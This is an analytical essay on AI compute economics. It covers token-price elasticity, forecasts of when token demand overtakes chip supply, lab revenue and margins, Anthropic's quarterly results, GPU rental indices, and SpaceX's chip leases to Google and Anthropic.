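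The average price can also fall without any price cuts. Suppose a developer buys 10 million tokens from a frontier model at $10 per million, for $100. The next month the developer makes the same purchase and adds an agent that uses 40 million tokens from a cheap model at 50 cents per million, for $20. Token use rises fivefold, the average price falls 76% and spending rises 20%. The formula gives an elasticity of 1.1, although neither model's price changed.

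On OpenRouter, accounts that behave like agents sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. The average price they paid fell from $1.00 to $0.12 per million tokens between early January and early November, while the price paid by accounts that behave like people fell by half, from $0.82 to $0.41. Over the year to late November, the share of tokens going to open-weight models rose from 31% to 78%.

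These shifts make it hard to tell how chip use changed. Token counts exaggerate the growth in compute because much of the new traffic is cached text or goes to small models. Tencent's Hy4 Flash, one of the models that gained users in November, uses 12 billion weights per token, about three-eighths as many as Kimi K2.6.

Spending can understate demand for compute. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a closed model with an 80% margin, then moves the work to an open-weight model for $50, from a provider with a 10% margin. Spending halves, but the part that covers compute rises from $20 to $45. Flat spending on OpenRouter is therefore a bad sign for the labs' revenue, but it doesn't prove that demand for chips has stopped growing.

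Customers also differ in how they respond to lower prices. CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026) reports that large companies tend to keep the savings, while growing companies whose products are built around AI tend to use more. The average elasticity could therefore rise or fall as the mix of customers changes.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer chips

Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49% from late August into autumn 2026, while rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48%. Parekh treats this as short-term support for the Jevons paradox.

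The data are weaker than the matching numbers make them look. Parekh gives no source for the token prices. Closed models' list prices rarely change, so the 49% may well be a fall in the average price customers paid as they moved to cheaper models and cached more text. Tunguz, citing the data company Silicon Data, also reports a 48% rise in chip rents, but for neoclouds over a whole year. The two rent figures could match by chance, or one of the periods could be wrong.

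If rents rose 48% and token prices fell 49% on the same chips, each chip would have to produce 2.9 times as many tokens per hour (1.48 / 0.51) for its revenue to rise in proportion to its rent. Such a large gain in about three months is possible if most of the extra tokens came from a cache. Otherwise, margins must have shrunk. Either way, rents could have risen mainly because better agents attracted customers or because labs wanted more chips for research, rather than because tokens got cheaper.

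Anthropic's sales also don't isolate the effect of lower costs. Tunguz reports that the company's quarterly growth jumped from 48% to 132% when Opus 4.5 reduced the cost per task in November 2025, and infers an elasticity of demand well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also a more capable model, so some customers would have bought more even at the old cost.

The rebound alone is too weak to explain how fast the leading labs have grown. At an elasticity of 1.2, even a 13-fold fall in price would raise spending only 1.7-fold, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in early 2026. Most of that growth probably came from new models' abilities, which fits the condition in Epoch AI's argument. An efficiency gain of the kind Trask describes would leave the most chips idle if it came after models had stopped gaining new abilities.

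## When demand would overtake supply, and what that would do to prices

If supply and demand each grow by a steady factor every year, the time until demand catches up depends on how far apart they start and how fast the gap closes:

t = ln(S / D) / ln(gD / gS)

S is the number of tokens per second that existing chips can serve, and D is the number customers want at current prices. Each year, S grows by a factor of gS and D by a factor of gD. t is measured in years, and a negative t means demand already exceeds supply.

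### The crossing date

Epoch AI gives estimates for all four numbers. For requests with 25,000 input tokens, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could serve 6 billion output tokens a second, while software engineers might want between 0.2 and 4 billion. Supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold. For the high estimate of demand:

t = ln(6 / 4) / ln(10 / 3.4) = 0.405 / 1.079 ≈ 0.4 years

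The same calculation for other inputs gives a wide spread of dates:

| Input tokens | Supply, tokens per second | Years until demand of 4 billion catches up | Years until demand of 0.2 billion catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | Already ahead | 0.8 |

The demand figures best fit inputs of 25,000 tokens, because Epoch AI derived them by assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. With longer inputs, the same traffic contains fewer output tokens and the same budget buys fewer. At 128 input tokens per output token, Meta's traffic would include about a fifth as many output tokens, and Apple's $300 a day would buy about 7 million instead of 25 million. Demand would then be roughly 0.04 to 1.1 billion tokens a second. The high estimate would still be about twice the supply of 0.5 billion, rather than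 eight times, and reusing cached text could close a twofold gap.

The date when demand would overtake supply also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI measured supply at the end of 2025, and 0.4 years from then is May 2026. But much of the evidence on demand comes from spring 2026, when supply was already about two-thirds larger. If the projections of supply and demand both start in May 2026, the earlier crossing moves to spring 2027 and the later one to around the start of 2030.

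Growth rates have a larger effect than any of this. The next table keeps supply at 6 billion and changes only the growth rates:

| Supply growth per year | Demand growth per year | Years, demand of 4 billion | Years, demand of 0.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times | 10 times | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 4.6 times | 10 times | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 3.4 times | 5 times | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 4.6 times | 5 times | 4.9 | 41 |

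The figure of 41 years is too sensitive to be a forecast, because supply and demand would grow at almost the same rate and small changes in either would decide the outcome. If one of the starting estimates is off by a factor of two, the date when demand overtakes supply moves by eight months at growth rates of 3.4 and 10, but by more than eight years at 4.6 and 5.

Both assumptions behind the slower crunch have some support. The supply assumption of 4.6-fold annual growth comes from Epoch AI's measurement of capacity to run agents, although that pace probably won't last. On the demand side, Google's traffic has recently grown 4.5 to 4.7 times a year.

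The tenfold figure may also be too high because the formula requires the growth in demand at a constant price, and customers used more tokens partly because prices fell. If prices halved in a year and the elasticity of demand was 1, tenfold growth in use would mean only fivefold growth at the old price.

### Why the market tightened early

Chip rental became a seller's market around the end of 2025, well before most of these dates, although Epoch AI's figures suggest there should have been plenty of capacity. Epoch AI finds that the chips in its supply estimate could serve all the traffic in a worldwide count, about 5 billion input and output tokens a second, with a model like Kimi K2.6 at short or medium input lengths. At 25 input tokens for each output token, about 0.2 billion of those tokens are output, which is 3% of the 6 billion output tokens a second available.

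The difference must come from what the estimate leaves out. Labs keep half or more of their chips for research and training. Popular models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and customers want most of their tokens during working hours. If half the chips served customers and the average model needed three times as much chip time per token, supply would be 1 billion tokens a second instead of 6 billion. Demand of 0.2 billion tokens a second would then reach supply in 1.5 years, and demand of 4 billion would already be four times supply. But the estimate covers only about 40% of the world's AI compute, so true supply could be higher.

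Epoch AI concludes that a compute crunch is "likely near" if current trends continue, especially for agents with long inputs. It expects tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. These users wouldn't necessarily lose capability, because small models are improving quickly.

Epoch AI qualifies this conclusion because it doesn't know how large the models behind the token counts are, or how much of the growth came from small models or longer inputs. Its comparison also leaves out efficiency gains, which could raise or lower demand for large models. Still, Epoch AI points out that Anthropic has already lowered quotas at busy times and offered customers incentives to work at other times.

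### From a gap to a price

Once demand passes supply, customers can't use more tokens than the chips produce. Something has to reduce the amount they want, and in a market without quotas the price does it. If the price rises by a factor k and the elasticity is e, demand falls from D to D / k^e. Setting that equal to supply gives:

k = (D / S)^(1/e)

If demand is 50% above supply, the price must rise by half to balance them when the price elasticity of demand is 1. When the elasticity is 0.5, customers are less willing to cut back, so the price must rise to 2.25 times its original level.

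After the crossing, the ratio of demand to supply keeps growing by gD / gS each year. If higher prices don't bring any extra supply, the price therefore grows every year by a factor of:

(gD / gS)^(1/e)

| Elasticity | Supply × 3.4, demand × 10 | Supply × 3.4, demand × 5 | Supply × 4.6, demand × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 8.7 | × 2.2 | × 1.18 |
| 1 | × 2.9 | × 1.5 | × 1.09 |
| 2 | × 1.7 | × 1.2 | × 1.04 |

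This is the price of a token from a fixed model with a fixed input length. The rent for a given chip would rise by the same proportion if its software and the seller's margin didn't change. The average price customers pay could still fall, as it did in 2026, if they moved to smaller models.

The data from late 2026 suggest an elasticity near 1. At that value, the price would nearly triple every year if supply grew 3.4-fold a year and demand at constant prices grew 10-fold. Chip rents at neoclouds rose only 48% over a year, by the figure Tunguz cites, which is almost exactly the price rise that 5-fold demand growth would produce. The match is loose, since rents differ from token prices and some of the extra demand may have gone to previously idle chips. But it suggests that demand at constant prices has been outgrowing supply by much less than threefold a year.

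Demand also becomes more elastic over time. In the first month after a price rise, a company that has built its product around one model can do little except pay more or use less. Within a year it can switch models, shorten its prompts or run some jobs overnight. Prices could therefore jump at the start of a shortage and fall back later, even if no new chips arrived. With demand 50% above supply, a rise in elasticity from 0.5 to 1 would lower the price from 2.25 to 1.5 times its old level.

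### Tenfold revenue on three times the compute

In July 2026 Dwarkesh Patel used revenue growth, rather than token use, to argue that compute would become much more expensive. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and he expected it to reach $100–150 billion by the end of 2026. Another year of tenfold growth would take it to about $1 trillion. He saw no deep reason why the trend had to continue, but asked what would have to be true if it did, given that labs' compute only triples each year.

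A lab's revenue depends on four things:

revenue = compute price × compute × inference share / (1 − margin)

Multiplying the first three gives the lab's spending on compute for customers. The margin is the share of revenue left after paying for that compute. A lab that buys $10 billion of compute, uses half of it for inference and earns an 80% margin has revenue of 10 × 0.5 / 0.2 = $25 billion.

If compute triples and revenue grows tenfold, the other terms must supply the missing factor of 3.3. The table shows how far each would have to move if the others stayed fixed, for a lab that starts with a margin of 80% and an inference share of 50%:

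| Revenue growth | Compute growth | Margin needed | Or rise in compute price | Or inference share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times | 94% | × 3.3 | Impossible (167%) |
| 10 times | 4 times | 92% | × 2.5 | Impossible (125%) |
| 5 times | 3 times | 88% | × 1.7 | 83% |
| 5 times | 4 times | 84% | × 1.25 | 63% |

Dwarkesh rules out labs devoting a much larger share of their compute to inference, because they sell tokens largely to pay for training better models. A lab that used nearly all its compute to serve customers would in effect be admitting that progress had stalled. He also doubts that margins can reach about 95%, since rivals' models limit what a lab can charge. The remaining way to increase revenue tenfold is a rise in the price of compute, though margins could rise too. A 90% margin and a 1.7-fold rise in compute prices would be enough.

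This equation is true by definition, so it can't show what causes what. If a lab's suppliers raise their prices and its customers refuse to pay more, its margin falls and its revenue stays the same. One reader of Dwarkesh's essay asked how he got from revenue to margins. The argument is clearer in terms of what customers pay. If revenue grows tenfold while compute grows threefold, and the share of compute used for inference stays fixed, customers must pay 3.3 times as much for each unit of inference compute. The margin and the compute price then determine how the lab and its suppliers divide that money.

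Customers would pay that much more only if better models did more valuable work with the same chips. If revenue grew fivefold, they would need to pay only 1.7 times as much, and modest increases in both margins and rents would account for that rise.

Labs' compute might also more than triple each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and these growth rates continue. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's total. Even before then, the labs would have to take capacity that other buyers want, which would push up rental prices.

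Dylan Patel expects the labs' share to rise faster. In an August interview with Dwarkesh, he said that existing contracts would give OpenAI and Anthropic 40–50% of the compute added in 2027. To reach a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, they would need 70–80% of what the world adds that year. He thinks they could get that much only by paying $25–50 million a year per megawatt, compared with $10–15 million for most compute now.

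### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in November 2026, while preparing to go public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. But quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. Four quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by 4.7, so Anthropic's latest pace is closer to the fivefold case than the tenfold one.

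The monthly figures imply even slower growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives annualised revenue of about $81 billion, up from the $65 billion that You and Bye report for the end of July. Revenue therefore rose by a quarter in three months, equivalent to 2.4-fold a year. To reach even the bottom of Dwarkesh's range by the end of December, Anthropic would have to grow almost as much in two months as it had in the previous three.

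The cost of compute rose, as Dwarkesh expected. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48%. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute, including $5 billion on short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost twice as much per unit, it would have taken about half of the spending but provided only about a third of the compute.

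As a result, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, including compute for research and training, fell from just over $2 to $1.72. In Dwarkesh's equation, this ratio equals the share of compute used for inference divided by (1 − inference margin). Dylan Patel says labs typically use about 40% of their compute for inference. If Anthropic did so in both quarters, its inference margin fell from about 81% to 77%. Alternatively, the margin may have stayed at 81% while the inference share fell from 40% to 33%, which would fit Patel's claim that labs are moving compute into research.

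Either way, Anthropic did not earn more per dollar spent on compute. It may have earned more per chip, but only if the average price it paid for compute rose by more than about a fifth. Nolan reports that contract discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

Dina cites TechCrunch's view that the dip in margins is probably temporary. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. If it succeeds, its average cost could fall even while new buyers face high rents. The third quarter supports Dwarkesh's claim that extra compute is expensive when a lab needs it quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about the price of compute under long contracts.

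### The ceiling and the floor

Evans describes the price of a token as lying somewhere between what it costs the seller to produce one more and what the buyer can earn by using it. The same limits apply to chip time. The table puts them in millions of dollars a year per megawatt:

| Millions of dollars per megawatt per year | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Running a data centre that already exists |
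| 8.5 | Building and running a new one |
| 10–15 | What most labs pay for compute (Dylan Patel) |
| 25–40 | What SpaceX has charged for short-term leases (Dylan Patel) |
| Up to 50 | Anthropic's revenue from inference (Dylan Patel) |
| 100 | 1,000 office workers at $100,000 each |

The two lowest figures are from Epoch AI. *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Once the data centre is built, its owner earns more by renting out the chips than by switching them off as long as the rent exceeds the running cost, so the running cost is the floor for the rent.

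Electricity makes up most of that cost. Epoch AI assumes in its cost model that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads take 14% more power on top of that. On those assumptions, electricity for a gigawatt of servers costs about $590 million a year.

In the model, the full cost to a large US cloud company is $8.5 million a year per megawatt, with construction costs spread over the life of the equipment. Rents above that level encourage companies to build. The full cost would rise to about $13 million if the chips stayed useful for three years and fall to $7 million if they stayed useful for seven. The $10–15 million that labs pay may therefore include a large profit for the owner or almost none.

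The price ceiling is much harder to estimate. Dwarkesh puts an H100 that does a software engineer's job at $250,000 a year, based on today's salaries, which is about $28.50 an hour. He calls this 15 times the spot price, but it is closer to ten times the July 2026 price of $2.74 on the index Galaxy uses.

A chip would rent for $250,000 a year only if there were too few chips for all the jobs worth that much. Suppose there are 100 identical chips. Twenty jobs could each pay $250,000 a year for one, another 40 could pay $100,000, and another 100 could pay $20,000. The 60 more valuable jobs each get a chip, and the other 40 chips go to jobs worth $20,000. Because the chips are identical, they all rent for what the least valuable job that gets one can pay. Here that is $20,000, even for the chips doing the most valuable work. If there were only 50 chips, the last ones would go to jobs worth $100,000,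 and every chip would rent for that much.

One of Dwarkesh's readers makes a related objection, that the $250,000 is a claim about value, not price. If several labs offer equally good AI engineers, competition will push the price of their work down towards cost. Customers keep the gain if chips are plentiful, but if chips are scarce, the labs bid against each other for them and the gain goes to whoever owns the chips, or to the makers of whatever part limits production. Competition between labs therefore reduces their margins but doesn't necessarily make compute cheaper.

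The reader contrasts this with Bitcoin mining, where the network pays out a fixed number of new coins however many machines take part, so each machine that joins reduces what the others earn, until profits are thin. AI has no fixed total to share, so high rents can last as long as something limits the number of chips.

### How much an extra engineer is worth

Salaries would not stay at $250,000 if AI greatly increased the number of engineers. The world has about 30 million software engineers and, on recent growth rates, should have more than 60 million H100-equivalents some time in 2027. If each of 60 million chips did one engineer's work, the supply of engineering would triple. The effect on pay depends on the elasticity of demand for engineering:

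| Elasticity of demand for engineering | Value of an engineer's work per year | Highest rent per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $28,000 | $3.20 |
| 1 | $83,000 | $9.50 |
| 2 | $144,000 | $16.50 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, human-level AI engineers would hardly raise rents above their July level. This calculation assumes every chip does software work. In practice, many chips would do other jobs, so pay would fall less. But the calculation also starts from a high American salary that most of the world's engineers don't earn.

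Dwarkesh anticipates the objection and compares it with the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because more workers allow more specialisation and invention. He admits that AI might add workers too quickly for this to hold.

Readers doubted the comparison of AI workers to immigrants for two reasons. A company can copy an AI worker at once, while immigrants arrive over many years and the economy adjusts to them. Immigrants also create work for others by spending their wages, which AI systems don't do. The objection about spending is weaker, because the owners of the chips and the buyers of cheaper software can spend what they gain. The objection about speed is a serious problem for Dwarkesh's forecast of high compute prices by 2028, because a wage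 that recovers only in the long run can't support those prices that soon.

The reader who pointed out that compute can't speed up work in the physical world suggested that an H100 might earn $250,000 a year at first, then only $50,000 once agents had taken over most coding. The lower figure is $5.70 an hour, still about twice the July price.

Dylan Patel expects a much smaller rise in most contract prices. He thinks the labs' revenue could reach $70–80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, but expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt. Most data-centre developers have to sign a customer before they can borrow, so they can't hold out for the highest price. SpaceX and Meta can, because they can build first and look for customers later.

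### Why expensive compute could favour the best model

Some readers thought that cheap open-weight models from China would stop prices from rising. Others pointed out that these models need chips too, so higher chip rents would also make them more expensive. Dwarkesh argues that expensive compute would help the labs with the best models because of the Alchian–Allen effect. When the same fixed cost is added to a good product and a cheaper, worse one, the good product becomes cheaper relative to the worse one, and buyers shift towards it.

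Suppose a task takes one chip-hour on either of two models. With the open-weight model, the customer pays only the chip's rent, while the best model's developer adds a fee of $4. If the rent is $2 an hour, the task costs $2 on the open-weight model and $6 on the best model, which is three times as much. If the rent is $20 an hour, the task costs $20 or $24, so the best model is only 20% more expensive. A customer who must spend $20 anyway has more reason to pay the extra $4.

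The advantage is larger if the weaker model needs more compute for the same result. If it needs two chip-hours and the best model needs one, a customer would pay up to $4 to use the best model when chips cost $2 an hour, and up to $40 when they cost $20. After paying for the chip-hour, the lab could keep $2 in the first case and $20 in the second.

That is ten times as much profit per task, but the margin is 50% in both cases. If a lab's only advantage is that its model needs less chip time, expensive compute raises its profit in dollars without raising its percentage margin. Dwarkesh's claim that labs could charge "MUCH higher margins" is therefore true only in dollars, unless their lead over rivals also grows. The revenue equation uses the percentage margin, so this effect can't supply the missing factor of 3.3 by raising margins.

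The effect can also work in reverse, with expensive compute giving customers a stronger reason to choose a small model. This can happen on easy tasks, where a small model may need far less chip time than a large one. Suppose the small model takes half an hour, while the best model takes an hour and adds a $1 fee. The small model saves the customer $2 if chip time costs $2 an hour, and $11 if it costs $20 an hour.

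Which model makes better use of chips depends on the task. One reader suggested that ten copies of the open-weight model GLM-5.5 might be a better use of them than one copy of GPT-6. Another replied that on some problems ten runs of Anthropic's Fable 5 would succeed where a thousand runs of GLM-5.5 would all fail. Higher rents would therefore push hard tasks towards the best models and easy tasks towards the smallest models that can do them. Epoch AI expects a similar split.

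Dwarkesh also predicts that high prices will drive out low-value uses such as AI-generated short videos, but his readers make a better case against this, at least for text. Users care about the price of a task, and the price of a fixed level of performance has recently fallen about 13-fold a year. If efficiency gains alone produced a drop that large, a tenfold rise in compute rents over the same year would still leave the task about a quarter cheaper. Existing uses would be at risk only if efficiency gains slowed sharply or the labs didn't pass them on to users.

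### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Forecasts of lasting scarcity have a poor reputation, partly because of a bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich made with the economist Julian Simon in 1980. Ehrlich bet that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, but they became cheaper. High prices had led mining companies to find more metal and manufacturers to use less of it. Dwarkesh raises the comparison himself and notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

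He replies that the supply of compute responds to price much less than the supply of metals does. The supply of lithography machines limits new factories until at least 2030, and the advanced wafers that can be diverted from phones and computers to AI chips are running out. Buyers of compute also have fewer substitutes. A manufacturer can replace copper with aluminium in many products, but nothing can replace an AI chip at a similar cost.

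The incentive to expand is enormous, as Dwarkesh told Dylan Patel in their interview. He estimates that about $6 billion of investment in chip factories adds enough capacity to make one gigawatt of chips every year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, the chips made over five years will earn:

(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × $100 billion = $1.5 trillion

The first year's chips work for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. Even at $50 billion per gigawatt each year, the highest revenue that Dylan Patel reports for Anthropic, total revenue is $750 billion. Most of that has to pay for the chips, buildings, electricity and research, but an investor would still expect many more chip factories to be built.

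Dylan Patel agrees that suppliers will expand, but slowly, because the signal to expand takes a long time to reach companies such as the mirror maker Zeiss. He says that in early 2026 people at Zeiss didn't think they would need enough mirrors for 100 machines a year by 2030. By August they accepted that target, although he thinks the economics already justified a higher one. He doubts that anyone will give Zeiss $10 billion to expand faster in the next few years, because the labs don't yet earn enough to fund their suppliers' expansion and the rest of the industry has other uses for its capital.

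Dwarkesh's reply is convincing about the supply of chips over the next two or three years, but less so about demand, because customers can economise on chip time much faster than manufacturers learned to economise on metal. A company can switch to a smaller model in a day. A ten-year bet would be riskier still, because ten years is long enough to build new factories and train more specialists. Dwarkesh doesn't make that bet. He limits his forecast to the period in which compute only triples each year, and expects compute to become cheap again eventually, perhaps when robots can turn sand and copper into computers.

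## What chip rental prices have shown

Chip rental prices can be used to test forecasts of scarcity, but the result depends on the source of the figures. In spring 2026, an Nvidia B200 cost $3.68 an hour on SemiAnalysis' composite index and $4.95 on an index from Ornn, a company that tracks chip rents. SemiAnalysis also reported that Amazon's cloud customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for the same chip, on terms that let Amazon take it back at short notice.

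### What each index counts

Ornn's index of chip rental prices is based on completed deals. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports the two companies' claim that no earlier index used only completed deals. Intercontinental Exchange, which runs financial exchanges, plans to base futures on the index. These contracts pay out in cash according to later spot rental prices, so a company can use them to protect itself against a rise or fall in those prices.

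Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index based on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, adjusted for differences between H100 systems. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, renters and intermediaries each month for its index of one-year H100 contracts, and checks their answers against deals it knows about or helped to arrange. Its hourly composite index relies mainly on posted prices and gives the most weight to hyperscalers.

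| Index | What it counts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Completed short-term rentals | Few chips may be changing hands |
| Silicon Data | Prices on rental platforms | Customers may not pay the listed price |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | Contract prices from a monthly survey | The result depends on who answers |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Mostly posted prices, plus the survey for H100s | Posted prices change late, even when chips have sold out |

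The composite is also designed to move slowly. It excludes sudden jumps that look implausible, and if a provider's price is missing for an hour, it reuses the last one for a while.

These differences can make a newer, much faster chip look cheaper than an older one. In early March 2026, Ornn's price for a B200 was $2.31, while SemiAnalysis found that a one-year contract for the older H100 was $2.35 that month, so the two prices can't describe the same market. Ornn's deals may have been small or easy to interrupt. The H100 contracts guaranteed a chip for a year, and SemiAnalysis could hardly find one to rent at the time.

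Two clusters with the same chips can differ in value because their output depends on how the owner has connected and configured them, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*. The article also notes that many companies in the rental market own stakes in Silicon Data, which wants to be the market's "independent referee". SemiAnalysis has an interest too, because it helps to arrange rentals. Following one index over time is safer than comparing prices from different indices.

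### The long fall in H100 rents

The H100's first years were a time of shortage, when server makers could raise their prices and profit margins sharply. SemiAnalysis' price history begins then:

| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contracts, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
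| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The midpoint of the contract range fell 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. The composite fell faster, partly because it started higher. In late 2023 it was more than twice the contract price, so a customer could save over half by committing for a year.

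Even when rents were lowest, H100s were not in a deep glut. On a typical one-year contract, they still rented for $1.70 an hour, 30 cents more than Patel's $1.40 estimate of their full cost. If there had been far too many chips, rents would have fallen towards the much lower cost of running them.

According to SemiAnalysis, most of the industry expected rental prices to keep falling because Nvidia's Blackwell chips were about to make computing much cheaper. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming that a chip would stay useful for six years. The investor Michael Burry thought three years or less was more realistic.

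Patel sets out the reasoning behind this view. Every two years or so, Nvidia releases a chip that does three or four times as much work and costs one and a half to two times as much. If a new chip does three times the work at one and a half times the price, the old chip has to become cheaper to compete:

new rent for the old chip = $2 × 1.5 / 3 = $1

By this logic, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1 in 2026 and about 70 cents in 2027, once Nvidia's Rubin chips were plentiful. In March 2026, the rate on a one-year contract was $2.35 an hour, more than twice the predicted price.

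Patel argues that the calculation only works if customers can get as many new chips as they want. When new chips are scarce, the rent for an old one depends on how much money customers can make with it, and better models had raised that amount. GPT-5.4 uses fewer weights per token than GPT-4, so an H100 can produce more tokens with it, and those tokens are more useful. Patel guesses that the market for GPT-4's output was at most tens of billions of dollars, while the market for GPT-5.4's could exceed $100 billion.

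The explanation fits what happened, but the forecast could still hold if Blackwell and Rubin chips became easy to rent. The old calculation would then apply again, and H100 rents could fall by more than half.

Rents also rose because memory became more expensive, which had nothing to do with better models. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected a good return. This held back supply while demand was growing.

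### The rise from spring to autumn 2026

The date of the low point depends on the index. SemiAnalysis' one-year contracts were cheapest in October 2025, while Ornn's B200 price was still $2.31 in early March, then more than doubled to $4.95 in six weeks. Tunguz reports that the gap between the B200 and the older H200 grew from 28 cents to $1.80 over the same period, which implies that the H200 rose from $2.03 to $3.15.

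Tunguz also finds that jumps in the B200 rental price since September 2025 coincided with major model releases. That fits Patel's idea that better models make chips more valuable. But labs release models so often that a rise in rental prices will usually happen close to a release.

Other signs of scarcity were easier to interpret. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none left. Customers were renewing H100 leases at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some customers were dividing up their clusters and subletting them. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

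SemiAnalysis predicted in April that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. It reasoned that AI tools were worth five to ten times what they cost, so chips could become much more expensive before users cut back. The forecast mostly held for about six months, although the H100 index that Galaxy uses dropped 16% between May and July, from $3.28 to $2.74. Yet *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave told investors it had raised prices by about 25% across its chips in July.

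By early November, Ornn's H200 price had reached about $7.80, nearly four times its level in early March, whereas Silicon Data found that neocloud rents rose 48% over a year. With an elasticity of 1, Ornn's rise would mean that demand at constant prices had almost quadrupled relative to supply in eight months, while Silicon Data's would mean that it had grown by about half in a year. The lower estimate is probably closer for the market as a whole, because Ornn's rise started near a low point and covers only short rentals.

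### Why a short lease costs so much more

Cape Fear Advisors compared prices in company filings and presentations by how long the tenant had to commit. IREN and Nscale are neoclouds. The last column converts the prices at 480 chips per megawatt, based on SemiAnalysis' estimate that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 GB300s:

| Commitment | Landlord and tenant | Millions of dollars per megawatt per year | Dollars per hour if every chip were a GB300 |
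|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | CoreWeave, various tenants | About 40 | 9.50 |
| 3 years | IREN, various tenants | Over 20 | Over 4.75 |
| 5 years | IREN, Nvidia | 18.2–18.7 | 4.35–4.45 |
| 5 years or more | Nscale, average | 13.5 | 3.20 |
| 5 years | IREN, Microsoft | 9.7 | 2.30 |

Some of the spread has other causes. The companies signed these contracts at different times and for different chips, and they don't all measure megawatts the same way. Microsoft also has far better credit than most tenants, which lets its landlord borrow more cheaply.

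Much of the remaining difference could be because chip owners expect rental prices to fall. If an owner can charge $9.50 an hour today and expects the price to drop 40% every year, the average over five years is about $4.40, close to what Nvidia pays IREN under its five-year contract. That owner would find short leases and the five-year contract about equally attractive, even before counting the risk of idle chips. The high price of a short lease is therefore good evidence of a shortage now, but the much lower price of a long one suggests that owners don't expect the shortage to last.

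Dylan Patel said in August that most labs were paying $10–15 million a year per megawatt. IREN's recent three-year contracts cost more than that, and IREN was negotiating others at about $25 million.

### What Google and Anthropic pay SpaceX

SpaceX's contracts with its two largest tenants offer a rare look at what big customers pay. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and that Google agreed weeks later to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000. A month has about 730 hours, so:

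Google: $920 million / (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.46 per chip-hour

Anthropic: $1.25 billion / (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27 per chip-hour

Google pays more than twice as much per chip. The length of the contracts doesn't explain the difference, because both run to 2029 and let either side leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic rents more old chips. Its original deal covered more than 220,000 chips in SpaceX's first large AI data centre, Colossus 1, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). If the other 105,000 chips are as new as Google's and cost the same, they would account for $878 million of Anthropic's monthly bill. That would leave $372 million for the chips in Colossus 1, or about $2.30 an hour each, which is close to the price of a one-year H100 contract that spring.

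Google described its lease as "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for companies, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. Google designs its own chips, but it agreed to pay a high price, $11.46 an hour, to get capacity sooner.

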